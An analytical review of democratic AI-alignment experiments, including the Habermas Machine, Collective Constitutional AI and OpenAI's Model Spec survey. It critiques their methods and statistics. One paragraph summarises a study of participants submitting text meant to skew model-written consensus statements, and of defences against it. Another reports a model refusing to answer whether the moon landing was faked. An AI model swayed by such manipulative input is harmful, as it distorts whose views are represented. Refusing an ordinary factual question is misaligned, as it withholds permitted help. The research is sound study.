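For OpenAI, Fish and colleagues tried their slate method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to each user. They surveyed 100 Americans, who read some background, considered three example scenarios, answered four open questions and rated six sample statements that GPT-4 had written.

GPT-4 then drafted statements for groups of like-minded participants and predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. These predictions determined which five statements made the slate. If GPT-4 is wrong about what a group cares about, the same error could lead it to write a poor draft and predict a high rating for it.

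The team therefore checked the finished slate with real ratings from 100 new people. It matched each person to one of the five statements, 20 people per statement. Seventy-five said that their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Using new people was a good choice, because nobody could favour a statement for echoing their own words. But the first 100 people had no chance to object to how the model had represented their answers.

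The 93% figure is less impressive given the content of the slate. All five statements begin "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is". Four stress privacy, and the fifth is about avoiding false or misleading information. None rejects personalisation outright or endorses it without limits. The survey had asked people which rules they would impose, so we would expect the statements to be rules.

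The five statements may fairly represent what Americans think, or perhaps most people would accept almost any sentence in favour of privacy. Comparing the slate with its most popular single statement would help to tell which, and outsiders can try this because the team published the participants' full responses. In a later pilot on abortion, the researchers replaced their five-level rating scale with a seven-level one that had more grades of approval, so that participants could distinguish statements they broadly agreed with from ones that matched their views in detail.

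The instructions given to the drafting model also affect the statements it writes. For the abortion pilot, Fish and colleagues told it to include likely points of agreement and leave out anything a group member fundamentally disagreed with. In the sequel, Boehmer and colleagues asked for a "short, strong opinion that reflects a single, clear stance" and told the model not to list several viewpoints. The first instruction would tend to produce milder statements than the second, even from the same answers.

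### Case Law for AI Policy: who writes the cases

Participants in this project judged replies to particular questions instead of writing or approving general principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author has since begun working with the team, explains the reasoning. People who can't agree on a principle, or on what it means, may still agree about a case, and judges in common-law countries have built much of the law by deciding individual cases.

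The method gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 33 legal questions for *Case Repositories*, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice. One came from the owner of a mobile-game company who collected and sold the data of its millions of players and wanted a legal strategy. A collection with more questions from tenants or asylum seekers might lead people to different views on how cautious an AI should be.

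The team then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts identified facts that would change what they considered a good reply, such as whether children played the games. GPT-4 used these facts to write variations on the original cases. In the games case, the advertisers collect no data in one version, collect it separately in another, and share it with the company in a third.

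For every case, the researchers offered the same five kinds of reply:

- a warning that the question breaks the AI's content policy
- a refusal, with advice to see a professional
- a general answer without specific facts
- a detailed answer that cites relevant facts
- a question asking for more information

The researchers derived the list from how OpenAI's existing models answered. The list is sensible, but it limits participants to judging what the models already did. Someone who thinks an AI should draft a legal letter itself, or contact a lawyer on the user's behalf, has no reply to approve.

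The public takes part in the last step, when paid online workers rate how appropriate each reply is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also rewrite the cases and change which facts vary, so they have more control over the questions than participants had in the other three projects. Feng and colleagues describe this process as a proposal, and were still working out how to tell when they had enough judgements.

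Klingefjord and colleagues object that the method requires someone to decide in advance who the experts are. Feng and colleagues chose experts by their degrees, licences and professional practice, which would include a property lawyer but exclude a tenant who had successfully fought three evictions. The lawyer, though, is more likely to notice when a confidently worded answer is wrong in half the states.

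### What participants could change

Each team gave participants control over something, though rarely over the choices that shaped the result most:

| Project | Participants could vote on or edit | They saw it but could not change it | Researchers or software decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | Other people's answers; in the last dialogue, support for each clause | Background material | Which clauses to drop, which experts to ask, which groups to compare |
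| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Their own card; whether a person in a story became wiser | The three requests and the stories | What counts as a value, which pairs to compare, how to rank the values |
| Generative Social Choice | Ratings of sample statements; for the second 100 people, ratings of the slate | Background material and example scenarios | Which drafts to keep, how many statements to publish |
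| Case Law for AI Policy | Ratings of replies; the wording of cases | The five replies to each case | Which questions to start from, which kinds of reply to offer |

Democratic Fine-Tuning showed people most clearly what had happened to their contribution. At the end, the researchers showed each person their value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. The live sessions of Collective Dialogues showed people how many others agreed with their answers, but the self-paced sessions did not.

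### The teams' lessons

Many of the teams told OpenAI that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI suggests consulting people repeatedly or looking for deeper values that change less. Its summary gives no figures for these changes, and if a team asks different people each day, some of the change may come from the sample. A clause from Collective Dialogues calling for regular policy updates averaged 85% support, and it would help whether opinion changed or only the sample did.

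Recruitment was harder, and most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with little internet access. Like Konya and colleagues, some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler held discussions both online and in person, but speech-recognition software worked poorly for major Filipino languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. Participants can have little influence if the software garbles what they say. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, addressed recruitment by building a platform that pays African creatives for information about their designs and backgrounds.

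Some participants were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when a team was using it. Collective Dialogues found that people still trusted the process when it combined AI with human steps, such as expert revision and a final vote. This finding supports keeping people involved, but participants' trust doesn't show that those people chose well, and most participants never saw what the facilitators had discarded.

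The teams disagreed most about whether to look for one answer or several. Collective Dialogues looked for consensus. A few people in each of its sessions believed that it was always wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, and they lost every time. The team's rule protects a minority only if it belongs to one of the chosen demographic groups, and people with this belief could be of any age, religion or party. The Inclusive.AI team tried to record how strongly people felt by giving each person voting tokens to spread across statements, with more on those that mattered most to them. It found that people saw such methods as fairer and more democratic, provided that everyone had an equal say.

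Klingefjord and colleagues argue that searching for consensus picks "the fat middle of wisdom" and rewards vague statements. They give a fair example from Anthropic's public constitution, a principle that favours the response with "the most good qualities". But their list of comments that the Anthropic experiment supposedly found people shared wrongly includes "The AI should not give advice", which participants had voted down. Their own process also produces broad agreement, partly because the interview turns conflicting demands into milder values before anyone compares them. Where a conflict remained, about 4% of the time, they left it out of the graph and let the model use its discretion.

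Fish and colleagues allow several answers, but they fix the number in advance and leave readers to decide what to do with them. Konya and colleagues admit that their process can't directly handle questions that need a decision but have no consensus answer. For these, they suggest simply counting approval, which would have tied the two vaccine answers at 55%.

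## Controlled experiments: what changes when a component changes

Most of the teams OpenAI funded built and ran one process. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one part of a procedure and keep the rest the same, so any difference in the result beyond chance must come from that change. DeepMind and Anthropic both ran comparisons. A few changed a single component, but the best known changed several at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the difference.

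### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, picking one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The mediator and the machine each wrote a statement, and participants chose the machine's 56% of the time.

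The machine won about 56% of the choices, but amateurs still won more than 40%. The team's statistical model estimated the machine's chance of winning at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 53.5% to 61.4%.

The machine's odds of getting a higher rating were 54% better for the quality of the argument and 36% better for personal agreement. The larger lead on quality fits the way the team trained the drafter, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality.

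The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the mediators' statements, although the team had tried in several pilots to get the mediators to write more. Length affected all the ratings. The machine's statements still had higher endorsement after a statistical correction for length, but that correction depends on assumptions about how length affects ratings. A shared word limit would have made those assumptions unnecessary.

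Each mediator submitted one statement, while the machine used its reward model to choose one of sixteen drafts. The results therefore show that people accept the machine's statements at least as readily as a paid beginner's, but they don't show whether the machine did better because of its writing or its selection. The team could have separated the two by having the mediators write several drafts and using the reward model to choose among them.

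Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less like the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The article's summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, presumably because raters found its statements less like the writer's own opinion.

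### Taking the machine apart

Ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component, come closer to isolating the effect of a design choice. DeepMind's team tested the contributions of fine-tuning and the reward model with three more sets of participants, 1,692 people in all. Summarising the results in 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. The *Science* article reports the size of this effect only in its supplement.

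The finding suggests that the people who trained the reward model strongly influenced what groups endorsed. It is weaker evidence about the voting rule, because Tessler and colleagues credit the predictions and the rule together. To test whether groups would have liked Borda winners less than Schulze winners, the team would have had to keep the predictions and change only the rule.

Bakker and colleagues found something similar with the earlier system in 2022. People preferred the full system's statements to those of a fine-tuned version without the final ranking step. They also preferred the full system's statements more than 70% of the time to those of models that were only prompted.

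Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind then compared two ways of predicting people's rankings. Their fine-tuned version of Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model that they had only prompted. They attribute this mainly to the training on people's preferences. But Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a builder choosing between fine-tuning and prompting today would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

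*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a test with a seemingly contrary result. The researchers recreated the Habermas Machine's procedure with Gemma 2 9B, a small model that anyone can download, and varied the number of drafts from one to fifty. With one draft, there is no election. They scored the statements by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, where lower is better. For one, twenty and fifty drafts, the scores were 15.54, 19.61 and 15.55 with Gemma as the judge, and 12.20, 13.37 and 12.82 with another model, Llama. More drafts brought no clear improvement, and a simpler method, best-of-N, scored better with both judges at every number of drafts.

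No participants rated the statements, and the model that wrote them had no training on consensus, so this doesn't refute DeepMind's ablation. A simulated election can help only if the simulated votes resemble real ones. Anyone who copies the machine's architecture without collecting human rankings may therefore get little benefit from the simulated election.

### Leaving out what people wrote

In all three of DeepMind's main sets of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one, at rates of 68%, 64% and 66%. They may have preferred it partly because they had put effort into criticising the first statement, since people tend to value what they have worked for. To test this, the team ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them to write only some of the new statements.

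Participants ranked statements that used the critiques higher than statements that did not, even after a correction for length. This is the cleanest of DeepMind's experiments because the effort and timing were the same and only the machine's input differed, so the critiques account for the higher rankings. The human mediators had no critique stage and therefore no chance to revise their statements.

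In some groups, Bakker and colleagues gave the model only some members' opinions, without telling anyone, and then asked the whole group about the resulting statement. Members whose opinions the model had not seen were more likely to disagree with the statement.

That result is evidence against the suspicion that people will endorse any reasonable paragraph, whether or not the model has read their opinion. The experiment also imitates what happens when a moderator deletes a submission or a recruiter never invites someone. The groups were small, however, so one missing person was a large part of the input. Nobody has run the equivalent test on Collective Constitutional AI, for example by restoring the statements that moderators removed and holding the vote again.

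### Did the mediation change minds?

DeepMind's team measured group agreement before and after the discussions as the gap, in percentage points, between the share of a group that agrees with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", and the share that disagrees. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. After mediation, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of participants. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so a rise of eight points means about one person joined the majority in every five discussions.

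To check whether people had changed their minds simply from learning what others thought, the researchers recruited another 372 people, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement hardly changed, falling by half a point. If reading opinions had the same effect as mediation, a difference this large between the two would arise by chance about six times in a thousand.

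So reading five opinions isn't enough, but the mediated groups also ranked drafts, wrote critiques and saw what a possible agreement looked like. The experiment can't separate the effects of these steps. In the experiment with human mediators, opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds that the human won. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the format of private mediation may be responsible, whoever does the writing. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs a proper test.

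In the virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, all the groups discussed the same nine questions, which allowed the researchers to see whether separate groups moved the same way:

| Position | Support before | Support after | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
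| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if only chance were at work. With nine questions and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce at least one false positive in a little over a third of such assemblies. The results on prisons and asylum are too strong to attribute to chance, but one of the three marginal results could be a false positive. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this change was not statistically significant.

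The assembly had no comparison group that discussed the questions without the machine, so we don't know how far opinion on asylum would have moved if people had just spent the same quarter of an hour thinking and writing about it.

### A null result about bias

When opinions shift in the same direction across groups, people may have found the better arguments, as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped they would, or the AI may have been biased the same way in every group. Tessler and colleagues tested for this bias and report in their summary that the shifts were "not attributable to biases in the AI".

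For the test, they used a program that converts text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they used these numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Then they calculated the share of each group's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If the machine was shifting people's opinions, groups with a larger share of statements on that side should have moved further towards agreement.

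The groups did move slightly in the direction their statements leaned, but the relationship was not statistically significant (P = 0.152). At face value, the slope of 0.11 means that a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" would have 11 percentage points more people moving that way than a group whose statements never did. From the published figures, the confidence interval runs from about −4 to +26 points. The prison and asylum shifts were 15 and 12 points, so the data are compatible with no bias at all or with one large enough to matter a great deal.

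Their measure was also noisy. People's positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the ratings they gave themselves, so the two shared about 41% of their variation. Such noise usually pulls a slope towards zero and makes a real relationship harder to find.

A more basic problem is that the test compares groups with one another. If the machine had tilted every group's statement on prisons by the same amount, the groups would have differed little in their exposure, and the test could hardly have detected an effect. The measure could also miss a tilt in the choice of reasons rather than in the position taken. I would trust an experiment more if it gave similar groups statements from two drafting models with known, opposite leanings and compared people's final views.

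### How much of the minority survives

The same line through the numbers produced the team's best-known finding on fairness. For each discussion that began with a disagreement, the researchers treated the group statement's position as a mixture:

position of statement = w × average minority position + (1 − w) × average majority position

The weight w measures how much the minority influences the text. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements matched that share, at 0.29. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, that increase would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the middle.

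Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement tends to please the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority. Their experiment on ignoring critiques supports part of this explanation by showing that critiques affect how people rank the text. However, people's own opinions shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

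Chooi and colleagues object that the weight is an average over many discussions. A weight of 0.29 could mean that every minority got its fair share, or that half of them got twice their share and the other half got nothing. They want a rule that protects minorities in every discussion, and an average can't show whether a rule does that. The weight also measures only where a statement falls between yes and no. If the one person in the minority opposes lowering the voting age because of pressure from teachers, and the statement moves towards "no" because of public spending, the minority's weight increases even though the statement leaves out that person's reason.

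Later studies have looked more directly at whether particular opinions make it into a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. A second group of 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary. The study used these ratings to train a judge, a small model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

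They then asked 1,000 new people for their opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 for their opinions on how AI changes life. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. All 18 models represented the people who said it did less well than the rest. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When they instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. As a check, they divided the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, and the gap fell to 0.001 or 0.002.

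Changing the model doesn't seem to solve the problem, since average scores differed only modestly, from 0.550 for the worst model to 0.622 for the best. How the builders phrased the question also mattered for some models, and 11 of the 18 did better on two-sided questions than on open ones.

Still, the judge's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though this was much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model. With a correlation this low, the judge could be scoring unusual opinions lower regardless of what the summary contains. The random division doesn't rule this out, because it mixes usual and unusual opinions. The raters who trained the judge also hadn't contributed to the summaries they rated, unlike the people whose opinions it later scored.

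A gap isn't always unfair. Few people would expect a short summary of 1,000 opinions to include someone who uses AI to ferment kombucha, one of the unusual cases in the data. The tariff result is more worrying because the opinions concerned a policy with two clear sides. The two ways of finding a minority picked out mostly different people, with an overlap below ten percent. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite ordinary, sometimes in uncertain language, and the researchers suggest that models leave out such hesitant contributions.

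The Habermas Machine could also miss a minority's views earlier, when it predicts votes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that ADDI, a project funded by the European Union, tested how well six models predict people's policy choices. All six predicted more accurately than a baseline that assumes everyone agrees with their party on everything, but they were more accurate for liberal, college-educated and younger participants than for others. Tessler and colleagues warned of this kind of error in 2026 and called for targeted tests of how well their machine works for different parts of the population.

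### One constitution swapped for another

Collective Constitutional AI produced one controlled comparison. Huang and colleagues trained two models with the same data, settings, number of training steps, random seeds and prompts, and gave one the Public constitution and the other Anthropic's Standard constitution. They then ran both through a series of tests:

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
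|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, in Elo points | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Match with US political opinion (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher |

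The first three rows show no real difference. For the Elo scores, raters chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply, and Elo, a rating system from chess, turns those wins and losses into points. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means the Standard model would win about 53% of the time, which Huang and colleagues call only just significant. Their wording is confusing because they label the row "harmfulness" in the table but explain the gap as one in helpfulness in the text. Most likely, raters found the Standard model slightly safer. This is a small disadvantage of the Public constitution, though Huang and colleagues describe the models' performance as equivalent in the abstract.

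The bias test asks a model about a situation with too little information to answer, and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. For example, a pensioner and a student are standing at a ticket machine, and the question is which of them needed help. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The Public model did better in all nine categories, including age, race and religion, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle about people with disabilities may explain this.

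The Public constitution's general emphasis on objectivity could also explain the improvement on disability, since a model that avoids taking sides will more often answer that it can't tell. The team could have tested this by deleting the disability principle and retraining the model. If the improvement had remained, it would have come from other principles in the constitution.

OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers of different political groups. On this test, the Public model, which was trained on the public's principles, matched the public's opinions less well than the other model did. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the constitution made no measurable difference to that. Huang and colleagues believe that the Public model scored lower because it more often declined to give a political opinion, and a refusal does not match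 any group's answers. People can hold strong views on gun control and still want a chatbot that does not give opinions on it, so a close match with their opinions would not prove that a model follows their wishes.

The team also compared individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model gave a long explanation of why scientists accept that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the examples show that the models can behave differently but not how often they do in ordinary use. The team had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

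### Why two training runs can't separate the choices

Each constitution had only one training run. Using the same random seeds reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it, because the runs diverge as soon as the two constitutions lead to different picks. The nine results on bias also come from a single pair of models, so they are not independent confirmations. A second run with the same constitution would have shown how much the scores vary by chance.

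Even if chance played no part, the experiment compared two whole constitutions, so it can't show which difference between them reduced the bias. The Public constitution came from different people, and it also had more principles, fewer repetitions and more positive wording than Anthropic's. If the positive wording reduced the bias, Anthropic could have got the same improvement by rephrasing its own constitution, without consulting the public.

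Separating the builders' choices would have required further versions of the Public constitution:

| Choice | Version to compare with the original |
|---|---|
| Seed statements | Leave out the nine principles that began as seeds |
| Cut-off | Include statements down to a consensus score of 0.70 |
| Merging | Keep the roughly 113 winning statements separate |
| Translation | Quote participants' words and ask which response is most consistent with them |

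Leaving out the nine principles would test only what the seeds contributed to the text. To learn how the seeds influenced what participants wrote, the organisers would have to split new participants into two groups, show each group different seeds and hold a separate vote in each. The other comparisons need no new participants because the team released the votes and statements.

Four choices with two options each make 16 possible lists, so training three times on each would take 48 runs. Changing one choice at a time takes far fewer runs but misses effects that appear only when two choices are combined. Before any training, researchers could give the judging model the same 1,000 pairs of answers under both wordings of a principle and count how many of its picks change. If only five changed, the translation probably made little difference for those prompts. If 200 changed, the training run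 would be worthwhile.

### The same opinions, a different builder

This field most needs experiments that keep people's opinions fixed, change one design choice and ask people to judge both results. Such experiments are hard to find. DeepMind's ablations and its test of the critiques are the best examples, but both cover a single system and British participants. Recent studies have varied more of the design choices, but mostly with models in place of people. Chooi and colleagues varied the voting rule with simulated voters, and the comparison of 18 summarisers relied on a trained judge model.

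*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests how strategic input affects consensus statements. It uses opinions from a 2023 experiment in the UK to compare statements produced with and without an attack, in which a participant submits text designed to amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. Ready-made models were vulnerable. A combination of attack detection, more structured input and further training substantially reduced the cases in which the statement contradicted the majority's position. Because this measure is based on the majority's position, it is of little help in judging whether an attack, or the defence against it, removes a minority's view from the text.

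*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes running part of the missing experiment routinely. For every clause in a group statement, the software would rewrite the clause without the contributions that seem to have inspired it and measure the change. Participants could then see which of their contributions had made a difference, and could challenge a clause that misrepresented them. The paper also proposes ablations of the whole system, but it reports no results yet.

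A test with people would not have to be large, at least for the voting rule. A team could generate one set of drafts for each group, use the Schulze method to pick one and a veto rule to pick another, and ask the members which they prefer. The team would need about 550 independent choices to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a preference as strong as the 56% to 44% preference for the machine over human mediators. The real number would be higher because members of a group judge the same drafts, so their choices are not independent, and because the team would learn only how often the rule makes no difference from groups in which both rules pick the same draft.

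## Observed use: what companies and governments did with the results

Organisations that consult the public still decide how much of the input to use. OpenAI has described how it handled one consultation, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with the rules the company later published. They can see which proposals OpenAI accepted, but not what people would have proposed if asked about other topics.

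### A survey about the Model Spec

The consultation concerned the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI first published it in May 2024. The company announced a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more thorough survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their views in their own language but had to be able to read English, which probably favoured people with more schooling in Japan or Chile.

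Participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four answers to each request, and explained the ranking. In one request, a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. This format was sensible because few people would read a long policy document, and a ranking shows what they want in a particular case.

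It also let OpenAI set the agenda. The researchers based the requests on twelve principles in the Spec that they thought people could reasonably disagree about, such as expressing uncertainty and not producing erotica. The Spec's rules on privacy and on creators' rights were not among the twelve, so participants had little chance to object to them.

Language models also wrote the answers. In OpenAI's first account, three of the four answers represented different opinions on how best to reply, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different procedure, in which the researchers drew all four at random from answers written to simulate different viewpoints. In both versions, people could rank only those four answers, though they could explain in writing that they wanted a different kind.

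To compare people's rankings of answers with its Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same answers by it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

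OpenAI concluded that people "largely agree with the Spec", but the 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of it. The company acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A model trained on such data could match people's rankings even if the rules were poor. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be poor evidence of support for the Spec.

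The choice of requests, however, probably lowered the agreement figure. The researchers deliberately picked situations in which people might disagree, so agreement on everyday requests could well be higher.

### How disagreements became proposed edits

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into edits. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker then applied the new wording, and the researchers kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each edit, contradicted it or didn't address it.

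The two methods didn't always find the same things. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings, and OpenAI expects the manual method to work badly as surveys grow. OpenAI also tried running the automated method on large batches of conversations and on one conversation at a time. The resulting proposals overlapped substantially, so this choice seems to have mattered less.

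With either method, OpenAI had to guess the general rule behind a preference about one answer. If participants ranked a refusal to write a campaign speech last, they might want the model to write any political content, or they might only have disliked the tone of the refusal, and these explanations call for different edits.

OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the survey's limitations. It could have asked without recruiting anyone new, since 685 of them came back for a later study.

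### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey couldn't measure. It separated clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It said it was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority in the Spec.

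OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, gives three of the outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified the existing guidelines |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | The risk of large-scale individual targeting |
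| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | The need for more research and safeguards |

The new political wording appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. In one of the Spec's examples, the model agrees to write a persuasive speech for a candidate.

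This is good evidence that the survey led to a change in the official rules. But the change was small, because the old wording already permitted most of what the new wording permits. The new wording mainly removes a reason for the model to treat some politicians or subjects differently from others.

The October version also has an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people instead of refusing. This fits one of the areas where participants disagreed with the ranker, but OpenAI doesn't explain in that version where the example came from, so the example is weak evidence of the survey's influence.

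OpenAI had a strong reason for refusing the second proposal. It explains that if the model tailored political persuasion to users who asked for it, anyone could get around the rule against it by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. In the October Spec's example, a father of two daughters is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. Tailored persuasion can look harmless in a single conversation like this, but the approved reply gives him relevant information and general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him.

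Participants judged one conversation at a time, so their rankings couldn't reflect a harm that arises when a campaign sends a million tailored messages. OpenAI could have explained this risk and asked them again. If they had still wanted tailored content, the company would have been overruling an informed preference, and if they had changed their minds, there would have been no conflict.

The proposal would also have conflicted with another OpenAI policy. The company's help page *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits users from creating individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one first.

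OpenAI wrote in the October Spec that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in 2024, and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. A large share of the survey's participants also supported allowing erotica, but the restriction was still in place two months after the survey was published. If OpenAI lifts it, that won't be good evidence that the survey had any effect, because the company was already considering the change.

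In these three cases, OpenAI accepted the edit closest to its existing rules and kept the other two decisions for itself. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI's reasons were sensible. But it would be easier to judge how much public opinion influenced the decisions if OpenAI had said before the survey how much support a proposal needed and which risks would justify rejecting it anyway.

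### From rankings to criteria

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released CoVal, a dataset from the same participants that records why they preferred some answers. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. Language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

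The researchers published two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones. For the core version, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and, for each request, kept up to four highly rated ones that they considered compatible. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion in the full version was to stick to those advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The core version omits both and instead gives points for mentioning gender equality, so an answer that covered only what the user asked about would lose a quarter of the available points.

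The researchers also had to decide how much each criterion should count. In the full version, an answer that meets a criterion earns:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root makes extra raters count for less and less. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion written by a participant is also worth 10 points if that participant rates it 10, since nobody else saw it. Adding up the ratings would have given the first criterion 80 points and the second 10. The formula gives a lot of weight to ideas that only one person proposed, which protects unusual views but also rewards people for rating their own ideas highly.

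To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Of these people, 685 were returning participants and 297 were new ones from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core version did so for 76%.

Reducing the criteria to at most four changed the result for about 10% of pairs. This is useful evidence about that design choice because the two versions differed only in how they condensed the opinions. But the test was mild, since the three answers to each request were an already popular answer and two rewrites of it, which may not have differed much on the points that divide people.

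Some of the core criteria also fit together less well than the researchers intended. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the answer should avoid personal opinions. It should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people would call an opinion. GPT-5-Chat received credit for both, although its reply left a blank for the family's own belief and never said the relationships were equally legitimate. Whoever or whatever applies the criteria can therefore affect the score, even after people have settled the wording.

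Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to compare five of OpenAI's models. All scored well above 50%, and the lowest-scoring was an internal model that complied more often with potentially harmful requests. They present the scores as a way to diagnose differences, not as a target, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in, though this doesn't commit OpenAI to adopting what the public proposes.

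### AI representatives on Habermolt

OpenAI's participants at least wrote and ranked for themselves, but on Habermolt, a public website, an AI agent does both for each user. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

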